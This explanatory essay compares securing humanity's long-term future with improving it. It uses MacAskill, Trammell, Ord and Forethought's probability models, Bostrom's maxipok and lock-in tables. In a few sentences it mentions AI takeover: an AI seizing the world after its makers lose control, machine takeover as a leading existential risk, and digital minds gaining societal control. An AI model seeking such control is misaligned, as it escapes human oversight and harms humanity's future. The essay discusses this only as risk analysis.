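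Bostrom's answer is a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that can prevent destructive competition. It would have to form while those who care about more than survival still had enough power to create it. Ord suggests something more limited, a constitution for all settlements that would forbid hostile acts, weapons for attacking other settlements and the improper seizure of territory. Settlers would have to adopt it before they left, because nobody could catch a ship already travelling at nearly light speed.

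A constitution like this would leave later generations free to correct most of its founders' other mistakes. But enforcing it would require someone in every star system with enough power to stop anyone else, and once the founders were gone, people would have to rely on those enforcers to use their power only for this purpose.

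## Is it harder to secure a future with any value than to improve one?

Securing a future means raising P, the probability that it isn't valueless, and improving one means raising K, its expected value if it isn't valueless. Calling one task harder could mean that it is less likely to go well by default, that it leaves more value to gain, or that extra effort achieves less. A task can be harder in one of these senses but not another. MacAskill thinks that humanity will probably avoid catastrophe and then fall far short of the best feasible future, so on his view a near-best future is much less likely by default than a secure one. But if nobody can make a near-best future more likely, work on avoiding catastrophe still does more good.

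### How much each task could gain

The expected value of the future is P × K. If people raised P to 1 and left K alone, the expected value would be K, so

gain from securing = K − PK = (1 − P)K

If they raised K to 1 and left P alone, the expected value would be P, so

gain from improving = P − PK = P(1 − K)

Both lines subtract PK, so securing has more to gain exactly when K is larger than P.

| P | K | Gain from securing | Gain from improving | Improving divided by securing |
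|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The first four pairs of figures come from MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, who helped him write a supplement to the Better Futures essays. The pair 0.8 and 0.1 is close to MacAskill's own view. The last row describes a pessimist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain but expects any survivors to use the stars fairly well. For this person, there is 19 times as much to gain from securing the future as from improving it.

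The last column is the odds of survival, P/(1 − P), divided by the corresponding odds for K, K/(1 − K). With MacAskill's figures this is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. The ratio is very sensitive to small differences when P or K is close to 0 or 1. Raising the estimate of P from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the odds of survival about five times as high, although survival is very likely on both estimates.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's post announcing the series, concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. On his figures, if K is 0.1, securing a future has more to gain than improving one only when the chance of catastrophe is above 90 per cent. At even odds of survival, improving has nine times as much to gain.

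One reader of the post thought MacAskill far too optimistic about survival, because the people who have worked longest on controlling advanced AI tend to be the most worried. Another answered that worried people are more likely to enter the field and stay in it, and that skilled general forecasters often beat specialists. Neither had good data. Their disagreement matters less than it seems to, because most of the probabilities that people in this debate defend lie between 1 and 90 per cent, and over that range K is the larger source of disagreement. A pessimist about survival has to be fairly optimistic about the survivors to conclude that there is more to gain from securing a future than from improving one.

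Nobody will solve either problem completely, so smaller steps are more relevant. With P at 0.8 and K at 0.1, raising P by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising K by one point adds 0.008. Raising K from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives a similar example. It assumes a 10 per cent chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future, with all other surviving futures worth 1 per cent as much. The essay calculates that removing the risk of extinction would be worth as much as raising the odds of a near-best future by 1.9 per cent. Its inputs actually give about 1.2 percentage points, which makes its case slightly stronger.

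Progress on either task also makes the other more valuable. In MacAskill's example, solving both problems would gain 0.92, which is 0.18 more than the combined gains from solving each alone (0.02 and 0.72). The extra value comes from futures that are both saved and improved.

### How the cutoff changes the answer

These gains depend on where we draw the line between valueless futures and the rest. MacAskill and Trammell draw it at 0.001. Suppose that P is 0.8 on their definition, and that half of the futures above the line are worth 0.005 and half 0.195, so K is 0.1. Someone who thinks a future worth 0.005 has lost nearly everything might draw the line at 0.01 instead.

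| Cutoff | P | K | Gain from securing | Gain from improving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.322 | 2.8 |

Both rows describe the same world, but the second counts rescuing humanity from a future worth 0.005 as securing instead of improving, and much of the factor of 36 disappears. So we can infer from the ratio that most of the possible value lies above where we expect to end up, but not which projects would capture it. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge the related awkwardness that some takeovers by machines or small groups of people count as failures to survive and others only as low values of K.

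### If the future might be worse than nothing

The calculations so far assume that K is positive. If K is negative, raising P does harm, because it makes a future that is bad on average more likely. There is then always more to gain from improving the future than from securing it.

Even if K is positive, the worst futures can matter a great deal. Suppose K is 0.1 because 5 per cent of surviving futures are as bad as the best future is good, while the others average 0.158. Replacing the terrible futures with empty ones would add 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the expected value, twice as much as removing all risk of catastrophe. If 15 per cent of surviving futures were terrible, K would be about −0.02 and, on these figures, saving humanity would be a mistake if we set aside the interests of people alive today.

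Work to prevent terrible futures counts as improving the future, since it raises K, although it may look more like preventing disaster than building a utopia. MacAskill suspects that increasing the good in the future is usually a higher priority. One of his reasons is that many people who set out to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering have concluded that they don't know what would help.

Saving humanity may also gain less than the table suggests, because the worlds that need saving may not be typical. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are in one of two equally likely worlds.

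| | Chance of catastrophe | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2 per cent | 0.19 |
| Badly run world | 38 per cent | 0.01 |

The average risk is 20 per cent and the average of the two values is 0.1, as before. But if we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, we are probably in the badly run world. The probability is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 95 per cent, so the expected value of the future we have saved is

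0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

Removing all the risk then gains only 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.0038, about a fifth of the original 0.02. If badly run worlds were also more likely to end in cruelty, saving humanity could do harm in expectation even when the future as a whole looked good.

The two worlds are invented, and more dangerous worlds might instead have better futures if people survive. MacAskill and Trammell note that if computers can achieve much more than we think with the same hardware, powerful AI will arrive sooner and be more dangerous, but survivors will also be able to create more value. A reader of the announcement suggested that competition between people, firms and countries has driven much of human progress but also makes dangerous technology harder to control, so a world with a single strict government might be safer but worse. MacAskill replied that it is very unclear how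 much competition's past success tells us about the future. Nobody has measured how strong any of these links are, so the fivefold reduction is best treated as an illustration of how large the effect could be.

### Second chances

The best case for securing the future first is that people can correct a bad society but can't recover from extinction. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 1 per cent chance each century of correcting its worst moral mistake. The chance that it will have done so within 50,000 years is

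1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3 per cent

By Ord's figures, waiting 50,000 years before settling other galaxies would lose only about 1 in 100,000 of them. But a civilisation with a 1 per cent risk of destruction each century would have only a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99^500) of lasting that long. It would need to succeed only once to correct a mistake, but it would have to avoid destruction in every century.

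Securing the future would also be harder because people couldn't learn by failing. Reformers can try a constitution in one country, see what goes wrong and write a better one. But if an AI took over the world the first time its makers lost control of it, they would have no chance to correct their mistakes. On this view, the sensible plan is to keep civilisation alive and able to revise its decisions, and let people who know more decide how to use the stars.

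The plan fails if values or institutions become permanent before anyone corrects them. If each century has a small chance c of correction and a small chance l of lock-in, the chance that correction comes first is roughly c/(c + l).

| Chance of lock-in per century | Chance that a 1 per cent annual effort at reform comes first |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
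| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |

In this table, people work at reform every year but have only a 1 per cent chance per century of succeeding, as before. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. If so, humanity may get only one attempt at choosing good values, as well as only one at surviving.

Forethought proposes two responses. One is to delay lock-in, for instance by writing treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, or by temporarily banning claims to resources in space. The other is to improve whatever becomes permanent, for instance by ensuring that no single country or company controls the institutions that govern advanced AI. Delay fits well with the case for second chances because it keeps them available. People who think we should secure the future first could support delay without changing their other views.

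### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's version of the case for survival is a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok". Under this rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many equally plausible futures lie in between.

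In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought turns this condition into a more exact claim called Dichotomy. It has two parts:

- possible futures form two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and few lie between them;
- nothing we do can move futures out of those clusters.

If both parts are true, and people can affect the chance of ending up in the better cluster, almost all the good anyone can do for the far future comes from raising P. Earlier sections covered the main reasons to believe Dichotomy, none of which is secure: survivors might converge on the best values, a low ceiling might make near-best futures common, or only the best uses of resources might matter.

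To show what the rule leaves out, Forethought splits the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P₀ and K₀ be the values if someone simply wastes their time and money, and P₁ and K₁ the values if they act. Then:

P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

An action's existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Forethought's exact version of Bostrom's rule is that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best on existential impact. "Close" might mean 90 per cent of the greatest possible benefit overall and 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

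Forethought's main counterexample is a choice about world government. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, and so reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent for ever. If the future would otherwise be worth K₀, then:

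existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × K₀ = 0.01K₀

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95K₀ − K₀) = −0.05K₀

Forming the government would make the future worse by 0.04K₀ overall, yet under Bostrom's rule we should form it anyway. If the weapons carried a risk above 5 per cent, forming the government would be the better choice. The example therefore counts against giving existential risk absolute priority, but not against giving it a lot of weight. It also assumes we know that the loss would be permanent and 5 per cent, but any real estimate would be much less certain.

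### What uncertainty does to the all-or-nothing picture

Someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should generally not act as if it were. If you give Dichotomy even odds, and otherwise think the future is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, then you think there is a 40 per cent chance that the future will be worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so your view isn't all-or-nothing. Forethought allows an exception if the best futures would be far better in the worlds where Dichotomy holds, because those worlds could then dominate the calculation. But it finds no good reason to expect this if Dichotomy comes from convergence or a ceiling on value. The methods of comparison that would give this result for the best uses of resources also lead to undefined expected values.

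Convergence would raise K but, as noted earlier, make K harder to change. Suppose P is 0.8. If survivors converge, they reach a future worth 0.9 wherever they start. Otherwise, they stay at about 0.05, and any improvement people make now lasts.

| Chance that survivors converge | Value of one more point of P | Value of one more point at the start | Improving divided by securing |
|---|---|---|---|
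| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0080 | 16 |
| 20 per cent | 0.0022 | 0.0064 | 2.9 |
| 50 per cent | 0.0048 | 0.0040 | 0.8 |
| 90 per cent | 0.0082 | 0.0008 | 0.1 |

So a person can reject Dichotomy, give convergence only an even chance, and still find that a point of P is worth slightly more than a point of improvement. Uncertainty is enough reason to reject the claim that only existential risk matters, but it also reduces the advantage that improvement had when K was fixed at 0.1.

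Forethought's other general argument against Dichotomy rests on the division of resources among groups, discussed earlier. It works well if there are only a few groups, but with 10,000 independent groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of using its share well, the total would nearly always be very close to 0.05. Surviving futures would then form a tight cluster. Yet if better education or institutions raised each group's chance to 6 per cent, the whole cluster would move up by a fifth. So the important part of Dichotomy is the second, that nobody can move the clusters.

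A defender of Bostrom could also make the weaker claim that most ways of locking in a bad outcome would lose over 90 per cent of the value. Preventing them would then count as reducing existential risk, and his rule would give the right answer most of the time. That might be enough, since he offered it as a rule of thumb. One counterexample wouldn't refute it as it would a universal principle, and critics who want to replace it need a rule that works better in practice.

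In *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) recommend working on a wider set of "grand challenges". Forethought defines these as events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. This approach covers more of what matters but is harder to apply. China and the United States can agree that they don't want everyone to die even if they agree on nothing else, but two governments trying to improve the same lock-in might be working toward opposite results.

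### Ord's ways of changing a trajectory

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* compares securing and improving the future without using P and K. Ord plots the value humanity produces at each moment, v(t), from now until humanity ends at time τ. The area under this curve is the total value of the future, which equals the curve's average height, v̄, multiplied by τ. People can change the curve in several ways.

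| Change | Effect on the curve | Gain in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens a time d earlier, but the end stays put | about (final v − present v) × d |
| Advancement that also brings the end forward | Everything happens a time d earlier, including the end | about −(present v) × d |
| Speed-up | History runs g times as fast, but the end stays put | about (final v − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × τ |
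| Gain | Every moment is better by a fixed amount b | b × τ |
| Enhancement | Every moment is g times as good | (g − 1) × v̄ × τ |
| Better chance of survival | P becomes g times as large | (g − 1) × v̄ × τ, in expectation |

Speeding up general progress adds surprisingly little value. A one-year advance brings the whole future forward, but the value of doing so doesn't grow with the length of that future. If humanity spends most of a hundred trillion years at a steady, high level of value, reaching everything a year sooner adds about one part in 10^14 to the total. If the advance also brings forward the disaster that ends civilisation, its only effect is to skip a year of life at the present level.

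Improving the chance of survival and enhancing the future both multiply the future's expected value. Raising P, the chance of survival, from 0.8 to 0.81 multiplies it by 1.0125, and so does an enhancement that raises K from 0.1 to 0.10125. The length of the stelliferous era and the number of stars cancel out of the comparison, which helps because both are very uncertain. To choose between the two tasks, we only need to know which can multiply the expected value by more.

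The framework only works if total value is the sum of the value at each moment. It therefore fits the total view, but not a view that caps the combined value of everyone who will ever live.

Ord thinks securing the future has one large advantage over improving it, because few achievements are true enhancements, meaning permanent improvements that wouldn't have happened later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first only brought it forward. Similarly, when a scientist makes a discovery, someone else would usually have made it a few years later. Preventing extinction meets the standard much more easily, because nobody can undo extinction later. Ord accepts that improving people's values just before they become permanent could meet it too. The dispute about second chances is therefore also about how many true enhancements exist.

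A stronger claim would be that only extinction has lasting effects. Forethought points out that this wouldn't support Bostrom's rule either, because it would favour preventing the extinction of any civilisation that began with humans, including one made of machines. A machine takeover, which Ord ranked as the greatest existential risk, would no longer be worth preventing for the sake of the far future. Anyone who ranks it first already believes that something short of the end of civilisation can have permanent effects.

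### Which responds better to effort?

MacAskill and Trammell compare the two tasks by multiplying three things:

- scale, the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem;
- tractability, how much of the problem people solve when they increase the resources spent on it by a given percentage;
- neglectedness, how large a percentage increase one more person or dollar provides.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future has about 100 times the scale of securing it, is 10 to 100 times as neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying these guesses would make work on improving the future 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on securing it. They claim only that the two are at least comparable in value. That caution makes sense, because the tractability estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 100.

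Their argument that improving the future is neglected starts with self-interest. The American government values preventing one death at about 10 million dollars. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone in the country dies. They spend nowhere near that much, but warnings of disaster could persuade them to spend more. By contrast, hardly anyone would pay to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake. Bentham's Bulldog, who works for Forethought, says that only about ten people are trying specifically to bring about a near-best future. That count excludes people who campaign for justice or democracy, whose work may help as a side effect.

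One reader of MacAskill's announcement doubted that self-interest protects people very well, since they spend more on sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly all of them. Another pointed out that if one company thinks its technology is safe, everyone shares the danger, and a cautious rival gains little by stopping alone. So survival could remain badly neglected even if almost everyone wanted it.

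Neglect also stops being an advantage as more people join a field. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem solves the same fraction of it. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on securing the future, and that each doubling removes 10 per cent of the risk. If improving the future is ten times less tractable, each doubling removes 1 per cent of the shortfall; if it is a hundred times less tractable, each removes 0.1 per cent. The table compares the good that ten more people would do in each field, with P at 0.8 and K at 0.1.

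| People already working on improving | Advantage of improving if it is 10 times less tractable | Advantage if it is 100 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 25 |
| 100 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The next few people to join could do a lot of good in a field that should stay small. Under the less hopeful assumption, increasing the field from 10 people to 1,000 would raise K only from 0.1 to about 0.106.

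MacAskill and Trammell give several reasons to expect slow progress on improving the future. A single foundation or government can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or develop lamps that kill germs in the air, but it can't settle on its own who owns distant galaxies or what legal rights digital minds have. Those questions require laws and often treaties, which people who profit from digital labour may oppose. Many of them will also be decided late, when much more capable advisers are available, so early work may turn out to be irrelevant.

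MacAskill and Trammell's best reason for hope is that about ten years ago, work on engineered diseases and hostile AI also looked impossible, and they were sceptical themselves. Research then made the problems clearer, and dozens of organisations now work on them. But the number of organisations doesn't show how much danger they have removed, and the growth of one field is weak evidence that another will grow. MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with small versions of the larger questions. For example, countries will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and the rules they choose could set a precedent for the stars. This is a practical place to start, but an early precedent could also fix in place a bad rule that later negotiators would have avoided.

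It may also be hard to tell which changes would improve the future. Another reader of the announcement thought that aiming for survival was a gamble, because the future might be bad, and that promoting good futures was safer. A critic replied that specific proposals for doing this are much riskier than the aim itself. For example, giving digital minds legal rights might protect them, but it could also hand them control of society. MacAskill accepted that any particular attempt to improve the future might backfire. Preventing extinction also has uncertain consequences, but people can at least agree on whether they have done it.
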